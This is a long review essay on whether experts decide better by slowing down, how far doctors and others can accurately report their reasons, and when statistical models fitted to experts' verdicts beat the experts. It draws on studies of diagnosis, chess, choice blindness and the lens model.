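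Another experiment found the opposite. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia into two groups and told one group after every case that they were behind schedule. That group spent 96 seconds per case and had an average accuracy score of 0.33, while the other group spent 152 seconds and scored 0.51.

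The results may conflict less than they seem to. Norman's careful residents spent less time per case than Alqahtani's hurried ones, so perhaps an extra 20 seconds is too little to matter but an extra minute is enough. The cases differed, though, so we can't compare the times exactly. The stress of being told they were late might also explain some of the hurried residents' worse performance. ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2018) ran a similar experiment with 75 residents, reported in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*. The residents under pressure again did worse, but they also reported more stress and thought of fewer possible diagnoses.

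When Alqahtani and colleagues looked back at their 2016 results, time pressure seemed to do harm only when the case was not too difficult and the doctor had intermediate expertise. This is weak evidence, because they found the pattern afterwards among 42 people, but it makes sense. Extra time wouldn't help a doctor who recognises the disease at once or one who has never learned about it.

### Why slow diagnoses are more often wrong

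Doctors in these experiments took longer over the cases they got wrong, by 17 seconds in Norman's study. People take longer over harder cases and also get more of them wrong, so this difference is not good evidence that thinking longer makes doctors worse or that intuition beats analysis.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment that still has this problem. They showed 117 residents some cases with correct diagnoses attached, then asked them to diagnose eight others. Four of the eight resembled cases they had just seen but had a different cause. The researchers randomly assigned which examples each resident saw. They hoped the examples would lead residents to the wrong diagnosis, an error called availability bias, but the examples had no significant effect. They then compared times and found that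 correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129 seconds.

Each resident was compared only with themselves, so the result can't be explained by good diagnosticians being fast. But the researchers didn't assign the residents' times at random. The residents also rated the cases they got right as less complex, and Staal and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

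Difficulty alone can make experts both slower and less accurate, as an experiment with neurologists shows. In *Thinking fast or slow?*, van den Berg, de Bruin and colleagues (2020) wrote two versions of each case, equal in length and leading to the same diagnosis. In the ambiguous version, irrelevant or conflicting details replaced one to three of the ten sentences. Sixteen neurologists, each with at least ten years' experience, took about 26 seconds over the ambiguous cases and 22 over the clear ones. Their accuracy was 1.61 out of 2 on the ambiguous cases, compared with 1.81 on the clear ones. Brain scans during the task showed no pronounced difference in the regions they used for the two kinds of case, though some regions worked together more closely on the ambiguous ones.

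In *Dual processing theory and experts' reasoning* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2015), 22 board-certified internists answered 32 exam questions and then described how they had thought about each. They were right about 60 percent of the time when they described recognising a pattern, but only 30 to 35 percent of the time when they described comparing diagnoses. The internists probably started comparing when they recognised nothing, so the gap may reflect harder questions rather than a worse way of thinking. They also gave their accounts after answering, and may have misdescribed what they did.

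Experiments that control doctors' time or instructions are better evidence than any number of comparisons between decisions that happened to be fast or slow. These experiments suggest that a little extra time usually makes no difference, and they don't show that it makes doctors perform worse.

### Structured reflection

Silvia Mamede, a researcher on medical education, and colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection, which is more specific than telling a doctor to be careful. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present if it were right but are missing. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and lists the same three kinds of findings for each.

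In the case of the sore leg, the procedure would require the physician to name at least one alternative to cellulitis and ask what each diagnosis fails to explain. This checks the favoured diagnosis and leaves less room for merely justifying it, because the physician has to write down the evidence against it. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, two reviews of attempts to improve diagnostic thinking rank the procedure among the most effective and most consistently successful.

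The individual studies are more mixed. Hartigan and colleagues describe one by Mamede's group in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In another, reflection counteracted residents' availability bias. Elsewhere, medical students who reconsidered their first diagnoses improved very little. *Diagnostic Reboot* cites a study in which the mnemonic "SLOW", which reminded doctors to think again about a case, made no difference to accuracy. Staal's team used Mamede's method of inducing availability bias and failed to induce any, so it is unclear how often reflection has such a bias to correct.

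The residents probably gained where the students lost because they knew more. Listing the findings that a disease should produce helps only someone who knows what those findings are. Research on diagnosis since the 1970s supports this. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, explain that both experts and students form a few hypotheses early in a consultation and then look for evidence. The experts start with better hypotheses rather than following a special procedure, and a doctor who does well on one case may do badly on the next, even within the same specialty.

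Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) review the literature in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* and argue that both fast and slow reasoning produce errors, usually because the doctor fails to retrieve the right knowledge rather than because the processing is faulty. In their view, whether a doctor reasons fast or slowly depends on the kind of knowledge they retrieve. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025) add that research doesn't support teaching emergency residents to correct their biases through analysis.

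The same four people wrote both of these reviews, and two of them also ran the experiments on slowing down, so the reviews' conclusions are not independent of each other. The reviews are also compatible with the successes of structured reflection. If errors come from failing to bring the right knowledge to mind, a procedure that prompts doctors to search their memories for alternatives could help those who have the knowledge, whereas a general instruction to be thorough might not.

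### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments used short written cases. The writer of each case had already noticed the relevant findings, put them into words and left out most of the rest. Such experiments can't measure how good experts are at noticing things for themselves, as the nurse had to when her patient was not "present in her eyes".

Written cases may also hide some benefits of deliberation. A physician who pauses at the bedside can ask about recent operations, examine the other leg or order a scan. Participants in these experiments could only spend the extra 20 seconds rereading the same facts, which is perhaps the least useful way to use a pause. Hartigan and colleagues mention one result from real hospital work, in which physicians used a guided reflection tool to review patients' readmissions. These physicians changed how they planned discharges, and fewer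 patients came back within 30 days. But they were learning from past cases rather than thinking longer about the patient in front of them.

Most participants were also trainees. Residents who diagnose fewer than half the cases correctly are poor evidence about the best experts, whom an engineer would want to copy. Monteiro's 46 emergency physicians and van den Berg's 16 neurologists are closer to that group, but only Monteiro tested whether telling physicians to go slowly made them more accurate.

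### Fast and slow chess

Chess avoids several of these problems. Top players have official ratings, the position on the board contains all the facts, and a strong computer program can judge how good each move was.

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the move that chess players preferred at first with the one they chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on easy and difficult problems alike. This comparison directly measures what deliberation adds to the same person's first impression. However, the problems were tactical positions with a clear best move, which players can often find by calculating. The gain might be smaller in quiet positions, where calculation is less useful for choosing a move.

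Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to count the serious mistakes that the same 23 grandmasters made in real slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made more and bigger mistakes in the rapid games, so even people with some of the best-trained intuitions in the world played worse when they had less time to check those intuitions.

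*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) suggests that most of the difference in skill between stronger and weaker chess players remains when they have almost no time to search through possible moves. Burns studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' overall ratings.

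Both findings can be true, because Burns measured whether the better player still wins, while Chabris and Hearst measured how good the moves were. If everyone blunders more in blitz, the players' ranking can stay almost the same while their moves get worse. Fast recognition may explain most of the difference between experts and other people, while deliberation still improves each expert's decisions. Deliberation may therefore be worth copying even if it contributes little to the gap between experts and novices, because it may prevent an expert's worst mistakes.

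A chess player can also use thinking time to work out what happens after a move and discover that it loses a piece. Norman's residents, rereading a written case, had no such way to find out that their diagnosis was wrong.

### When slow thought helps and when it harms

The evidence favours slow thought when the expert has relevant knowledge that the first impression left out, and a method for applying it. Calculation is such a method for chess players, and structured reflection seems to be one for residents with complex cases. Another 20 seconds with the same facts did not help the Canadian doctors. At the bedside, a pause may help mainly because the expert uses it to gather new information. Keswani and colleagues want AI to reason as people would with "sufficient time and information", but time and information may deserve very different weights.

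Deliberation doesn't improve a judgement when the first answer was already right or when the expert lacks the knowledge to correct it. Experts' sense of doubt is an imperfect guide to when checking an answer would help. The residents in Staal's study were about 12 points more confident, on a scale of 0 to 100, in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate. Residents wanted to look something up for 59 percent of their correct diagnoses and 68 percent of their incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

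These experiments also provide little evidence about choices such as who should get a kidney, because they score decisions against a correct answer. A physician who deliberates about fairness may apply a principle more consistently or notice a patient's claim that they missed when judging quickly. Both would be good reasons to deliberate, but tests of diagnostic accuracy could not confirm these benefits.

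Deliberation can also make a decision worse. Mamede's students were less accurate when they reflected on cases they didn't know enough about. Hartigan and colleagues warn that physicians who reason analytically may abandon their own sound judgement and defer to someone more senior, or diagnose a common disease because it is more probable when the patient has a rare one. In an emergency, people may not have time to deliberate. The firefighter who ordered the crew out of the burning house would have had less than a minute to work out what was wrong.

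## How far experts can report why they decided

Engineers who want to copy an expert's reasoning usually start by asking the expert to explain it, but psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to trust such explanations. In experiments, ordinary people have often given confident but mistaken reasons for their choices. Doctors report their reasons somewhat more accurately, though they claim to use far more information than their decisions reflect. Some nurses who couldn't explain their judgements at first gave useful answers when a skilled interviewer questioned them.

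### Reasons that people make up

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

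Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice are generally judging what would plausibly have caused it, not remembering how they made it. People mention the weave of a pair of stockings, for example, because a fine weave is a plausible reason to like them and their place on a table isn't. If so, people will often be right, since the true cause of a choice is often the obvious one, but an outsider could guess it just as well.

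Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application for a post as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Other people, who never saw the application and knew the details only in outline, guessed the effects about as accurately as the participants did for both ratings. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the exact figures mean little, but the similarity between the two groups is striking. Nisbett and Wilson argue that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate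 than an outsider's guess.

They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she looked at each pair in turn and chose the last, without knowing that the order mattered. That seems a fair point about introspection, but it doesn't help an engineer much, because a program that copied the expert's steps but left out what tipped the decision would often reach a different one.

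The stocking experiment also can't show which people were wrong, because some of them would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who are wrong. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

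People who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people must have invented their reasons. In the researchers' example, someone who had picked a blonde woman cites the dark hair of the woman now in the photograph. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as her smile when the woman now in front of them looked solemn, so they were still reporting something true about their choice.

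*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers missed at least half the swaps, even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a later thesis, Vogel found that people still failed to detect false feedback about their choices when told to look for it.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. They don't measure how often people do this when nobody has tricked them. The choices were also trivial, with no right answer and no skill involved. A doctor who prescribes a drug has years of training, a professional duty to consider certain facts, and much more at stake.

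### What doctors say and what they do

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) compared doctors' accounts of their prescribing with their actual decisions. Thirty-five general practitioners around Plymouth, England, read the records of 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol. Each record gave 13 facts, and the doctors rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each fact influenced each doctor's answers. Afterwards they asked the doctors to rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight they had given each fact.

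| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions clearly showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Wanting the treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 |
| Being male | 25 | 5 |

The doctors were right about the most important fact, cholesterol, but most of them overstated how many others they had used. They made 111 claims to have been influenced by the last four facts in the table, and the regressions supported at most 25 of those claims. Doctors were usually right when they said they had not used a fact, but less reliable when they said they had.

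Regression on 130 cases can miss a weak influence, so some of the doctors' unconfirmed claims may be true. But the doctors also misjudged the relative sizes of the influences. Their median rating was 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol, but family history's average weight in their decisions was only about a sixth of cholesterol's.

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found much the same across several tasks. On average, about four of the 12 or 13 available facts influenced a doctor's judgements. The weights doctors said they gave the facts moderately matched the weights they actually gave them, and doctors tended to overrate certain facts. Harries considered whether the doctors knew their own policies but couldn't put them into words, and whether the statistical model was too simple, but the evidence supported neither explanation for the mismatch.

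Harries also found that doctors' descriptions of how they prescribe were more alike than their actual prescribing. An engineer who interviewed ten doctors might therefore hear a consensus that was partly false.

The most likely explanation for the overstatement is that doctors remember what they looked at. In one of the two experiments in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 general practitioners chose which facts to see about each patient. Their ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had influenced their decisions. A doctor may ask every patient about family history, remember asking, and sincerely call it important, even though the answer hardly ever changes the prescription. This error is milder than the shoppers' because the doctor really did ask the question.

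The policy the doctors described might be better than the one they followed. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that family history matters but found it too hard to weigh so many facts at once. A program wouldn't have that difficulty, so if it followed the described policy, it would take family history into account every time and might treat patients better than the doctors did. Copying a reconstructed reason therefore doesn't always make a machine worse than the expert, though the dilemma tends to suggest it does.

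But an engineer would have to check each stated rule on its merits. Nineteen of the 34 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, who are at greater risk of heart disease, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some of the first group thought that treating cholesterol was pointless while the patient smoked, some hoped to use the drug to bargain with the patient, and some saw no reason to help people who wouldn't help themselves. The doctors may have reported all these reasons honestly, but a hospital might not want its software to follow any of them.

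Nisbett and Wilson discuss earlier studies that compared the weights experts said they gave to different factors with the weights they actually used. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Reviewers of those studies had stressed the serious discrepancies between the two sets of weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that they matched at all, because this was almost the only evidence they could find of people reporting such influences accurately. They suggest that these professionals were remembering rules they had learned in training, and could have recited the same weights before seeing a single case. If so, experts describe their decisions best when they follow textbook rules, which engineers have the least need to ask them about.

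### Better ways of asking

Nisbett and Wilson's critics reply that people know more about their own decisions than the early experiments suggested. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine features, and then to report how much weight they had given each feature. On average, the reports correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and at 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of about 0.44 for homes.

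These volunteers also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues paid other people to study a volunteer's choices and estimate the weights behind them, and these observers were clearly less accurate than the volunteers. The volunteers therefore seem to have known something that an outsider couldn't infer from the choices.

Morris and colleagues think that older studies underestimated self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone adds up all the features. Only 40 percent of their volunteers did, and many of the rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single feature. People reported these shortcuts less accurately than they reported what mattered to them. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified the method they had used, compared with 17 percent by chance. This matters because an engineer copying an expert's reasoning needs to know how the expert combines the features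 as well as which ones count.

The doctors' overstatement is probably real, because Harries looked for the kind of error that Morris and colleagues describe and didn't find it. Renting a home also differs from practising medicine. Nobody teaches renters which features they ought to consider, so they have less reason than doctors to confuse what they did with what they should have done. And the experimenters told the volunteers in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing and gave them a labelled list of features, whereas a nurse at the bedside has to pick out the relevant features herself.

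Another reply, from K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, is that people report their thoughts more reliably while doing a task than when explaining it afterwards. In the think-aloud method, people say whatever comes to mind as they work, and the researcher infers their thought process from the transcript. Participants don't have to explain why they did anything, the step Nisbett and Wilson distrust most.

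Nisbett and Wilson say that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports from people who have been coached and interrupted in the middle of a decision. They also say that reports probably become less accurate as time passes.

Think-aloud studies used to include only a handful of people because coding the transcripts took so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player had considered. Two of the researchers needed over eight hours on average to code 50 attempts by hand. The model coded nearly 5,000 in under two hours, for $74, though its diagrams matched the researchers' diagrams somewhat less closely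 than the researchers' diagrams matched each other.

Thinking aloud didn't seem to change how people reasoned. Players who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem. They solved 49 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent for players who worked silently, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a review of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

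Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, asked 20 general practitioners to think aloud while considering six patients. Some counted a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe the drug, and others as a reason not to. Evans and colleagues had found the same split by analysing decisions, which is modest evidence that the doctors' spoken thoughts reflected how they decided.

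But the Game of 24 suits the method unusually well, because players work through it in steps that are already in words and numbers. Even so, the researchers discarded about a fifth of the attempts because the player had said nothing relevant. An expert who recognises a situation may have no steps to say aloud.

An experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, shows that people can be unaware of what led them to a solution. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when Maier pressed them. Some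 people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that hint instead. Thinking aloud would have shown when people had the idea, but it probably wouldn't have shown what prompted it.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in newborn intensive care units. The nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how they could tell, the nurses couldn't say at first.

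The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding out which cues and circumstances influence an expert's decisions. They asked the nurses about particular incidents instead of how they recognised infection in general, and put together a range of cues and patterns from the answers. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and built a training programme to teach new nurses the early signs, which spread widely through the profession.

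It isn't clear whether the interviewers extracted knowledge the nurses already had or inferred something the nurses never knew. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish between the content of a person's mind, such as what she noticed or felt, and the process that led to a decision. They think people have good access to the content. A nurse may therefore accurately remember that an infant was an odd colour and had stopped feeding well, but not know which of these alarmed her. On this view, the researchers inferred how the nurses decided from what the nurses remembered. Kahneman and Klein roughly agree. They cite Nisbett and Wilson for the claim that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and say that researchers can use the interviews to make inferences about the process.

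The unfamiliar cues are good evidence that the nurses weren't just inventing plausible reasons. People who invent reasons draw on common beliefs, so outsiders can guess them. The textbooks of the time omitted some of the nurses' cues and contradicted others, so an outsider who had read them would have missed some cues and got others backwards. The nurses must have learned these cues from infants. But they might have known that a sign goes with infection and still raised the alarm because of a different sign. Finding the same cues at a second hospital doesn't rule this out.

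A better test would be whether the cues predict when a nurse raises the alarm over new infants. If they do, they describe her judgement. If they predict which infants are infected but not when she worries, they are medically useful but are little evidence of how she thinks. A hospital that wants a good alarm could be happy with either result, but cognitively aligned AI, which has to reason as the nurse does, needs cues that predict when she raises the alarm.

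Nisbett and Wilson's theory also suggests why an interview about one incident would work better than a general question. They expected people to overlook influences that are hard to put into words, such as another person's posture or gaze, and the influence of things that didn't happen. Both kinds are common when experts' intuition seems most impressive. One nurse noticed that her patient was not "present in her eyes", and the firefighter in Klein's study noticed that a burning house was too quiet. Going back over a single case gives the expert a chance to recall such details before settling on a more obvious reason.

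Guided questioning has also worked in a choice-blindness experiment. *A first person access* repeated the trick with the photographs but had an expert interviewer help people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80 percent of the swaps, whereas people in the original experiment had missed about 80 percent. The improvement mainly shows that they remembered which face they had chosen, and they could still have been wrong about what had attracted them to it.

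### Whether describing a skill can damage it

Putting an impression into words can make it worse. People who describe a face they have seen may be less able to recognise it later, an effect that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler named verbal overshadowing in 1990. Xie and Alanwar note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) that other researchers have replicated the effect, but that its size depends on when people describe the face.

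Much of what a nurse sees in a patient is as hard to describe as a face, so a hospital that wants its nurses to explain every alarm might worry that a poor description will displace a good impression. But the experiments tested memory for a face that someone had just seen, not a skill built up over many years, and there is little reason to think that an interview would make an experienced nurse forget what a sick infant looks like. The more realistic danger is that a nurse who has to write down her reasons before she can act will act only on what she can write down. Interviewers can avoid this by asking after she has decided.

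### Silence, partial reports and false reports

The claim that experts can't explain their decisions may mean that they can't report any of their reasons, that they report only some of them, or that they report reasons that didn't affect the decision. An engineer would have to handle each case differently.

When experts can't report why they decided, engineers have nothing to program, but they also aren't misled by a wrong explanation. The neonatal nurses seemed unable to explain their decisions until someone asked better questions. Their case suggests that some knowledge people call inexpressible can be put into words, and that the third premise of the dilemma, that recognition does not disclose its cues, is too strong if it means that nobody can ever find them out.

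Partial reports are more useful. When Evans's doctors said that a fact didn't matter to them, they were usually right, so an engineer could use their answers to list the facts worth considering, then estimate from the doctors' decisions how much each one counts. The main risk is that the list omits something the experts never thought to mention, such as how a patient's eyes look.

False reports do the most harm because they look like true ones. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on doctors' decisions and explanations. The model could learn to cite family history whenever a doctor would, even when it made no difference to the decision, and its explanations would sound right to the doctors who read them. The fourth premise, that experts often reconstruct their reasons, is true enough of the doctors studied that an engineer couldn't ignore it. Their decisions didn't support most of their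 claims about the lesser risk factors, though the doctors didn't invent their reasons entirely, as some people did with the photographs.

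## Copying the expert's verdicts

A statistical model fitted only to an expert's past verdicts often makes better decisions on new cases than the expert does, because experts are inconsistent and the model gives the same answer to the same case every time. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. It works well when the expert's skill lies in weighing recorded facts, but badly when the expert notices something important that nobody records.

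### Fitting a model to a judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so a statistician can't fit a formula to the outcomes. But the psychologist can record the same kinds of facts about every caller, such as the number of past attempts and whether a weapon is at hand, and rate the risk.

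The statistician turns each fact into a number and uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the psychologist's ratings:

rating ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here the x's are the facts and the b's are the weights. Regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's ratings and the psychologist's. The formula can then rate the next caller without the psychologist. The regression uses no data on which callers attempted suicide, so it doesn't correct the psychologist's mistaken beliefs.

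The formula does remove some other mistakes. Goldberg says boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead people to judge identical cases differently. Suppose the psychologist rates a caller's risk as 8 on Monday morning but would have rated an identical caller 6 on Friday afternoon. The formula might give 7 both times.

But the formula also leaves out any knowledge that doesn't fit a weighted sum. The psychologist may know, for instance, that a weapon in the house is much more alarming if the caller has attempted suicide before. The formula beats the psychologist only if it gains more from being consistent than it loses by omitting such knowledge.

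### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg tested the method on data Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Clinicians had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, a term then used for anxiety and other disorders in which people can still tell what is real. All the patients had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl gave 29 clinical psychologists each patient's scores on 11 scales of the test and asked them to rate the patient on 11 steps from least to most psychotic.

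The task should have favoured the psychologists. Meehl had chosen it because clinicians believed that the scales had to be read as a pattern and that adding them up would work very poorly.

Goldberg fitted a separate linear model to each psychologist's ratings, then compared how closely the psychologist and the model agreed with the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model did better than the psychologist. No psychologist beat their model by a sizeable margin.

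This result might have arisen because the models were tested on the same cases used to build them, so Goldberg also built models on some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Models built on half the patients still won 86 percent of the comparisons. Those built on a seventh won 79 percent, and those built on a tenth (86 patients) won 72 percent.

The models' advantage was reliable but small, as the correlations with the diagnoses show (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one):

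| Who or what judged the 861 patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Simple formula that adds three scales and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
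| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

Replacing the typical psychologist with a model closed only about a sixth of the gap between that psychologist and the best linear formula. Averaging all 29 psychologists closed more of it. Modelling the average didn't help further, because averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual inconsistency that a model would remove. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every patient, whereas a model of their average requires their judgments only once, to build it.

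Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist to copy without knowing the diagnoses, but didn't find one. The predictability of a psychologist's ratings was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group. Models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse, and nobody could have told which without the diagnoses. An engineer who doesn't know the correct answers would therefore do best to copy the group.

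The test scores may have influenced some of the diagnoses, which is a more serious weakness in these data than the small size of the effect. Goldberg marks only three of the seven sites as "uncontaminated", which presumably means that the people who diagnosed the patients there had not relied on the same test. At those sites the typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of just 0.15 to 0.20 with the diagnosis. The typical model did clearly better at one of them (0.25 against 0.15), slightly better at another (0.18 against 0.16) and worse at the third (0.13 against 0.20). So the models' almost complete success against the psychologists depends partly on diagnoses that may be contaminated.

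An older experiment that Goldberg recounts doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters set the right answers themselves. Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. After long training, one person's judgements correlated at 0.84 with the right answers. A linear model of the same person's judgements reached 0.89, even though the rule wasn't linear.

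### The lens model equation

An equation from the 1960s shows when a copy will beat the original. It belongs to the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person sees the world only through cues, as if through a lens. A judge's accuracy is

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

To calculate the terms, researchers fit one linear model to the judge's ratings and another to the true outcomes, using the same cues for both.

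- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear models. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as they deserve.
- Rₑ is how well the linear model of the outcomes predicts them. It is low when the cues say little about what will happen.
- Rₛ is how well the linear model of the judge predicts the judge's ratings.
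- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge departs from the weighted sum in the right cases.

A linear formula predicts itself perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second term of the equation becomes zero. The accuracy of the model of the judge is therefore G·Rₑ.

A judge with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.6 has nearly the right weights but applies them erratically. If C is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38, while the accuracy of a model built entirely from that judge's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

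If C is 0.5, the second half of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.29. This raises the judge's accuracy to 0.66, while the model's is still 0.63. The judge's apparently erratic ratings partly reflected knowledge that the linear model missed. With these values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ, the judge is more accurate than the model when C is above about 0.44.

Researchers often call Rₛ consistency, but a low value doesn't always mean the judge is inconsistent. A tired judge who gives different answers to identical cases will have a low Rₛ, but so may a judge who always follows the same complicated rule, like the kidney doctor whose rule changes when one patient has waited more than five years. Only C distinguishes the two, because random variation doesn't correlate with anything. Calculating C requires the true outcomes, so a hospital that has only its experts' verdicts can't tell from the equation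 whether a copy would remove noise or skill.

Goldberg's typical psychologist had G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first half of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. So the psychologists were right that they could read some patterns a weighted sum missed, but this knowledge added slightly less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

### How often the copy wins

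In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The published version (2008) counts 249 tasks. In the larger set, people's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' averaged 0.64. On average, G was 0.81, Rₑ was 0.79, Rₛ was 0.80 and C was only 0.05. The models were more accurate in every category of task and judge that Karelaia and Hogarth examined.

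These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and many didn't report C, in which case Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. They also calculated the models' accuracy as G·Rₑ instead of testing the models on new cases, which they say is the only real test. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* says earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, and so may have misjudged how much results vary between studies.

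The model's advantage was also smaller for experts, the people an engineer would most want to copy. In tasks that involved experts, average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' other averages into the equation (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.74, Rₛ = 0.83) gives about 0.48 for the expert and 0.50 for the model. This calculation is rough because it treats averages from many tasks as if they described one person, but it suggests that the two perform about equally well.

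Models also had less of an advantage when people had to identify or estimate the cues themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those cases, compared with 0.03 when experimenters gave people the values. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher average as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out of the models.

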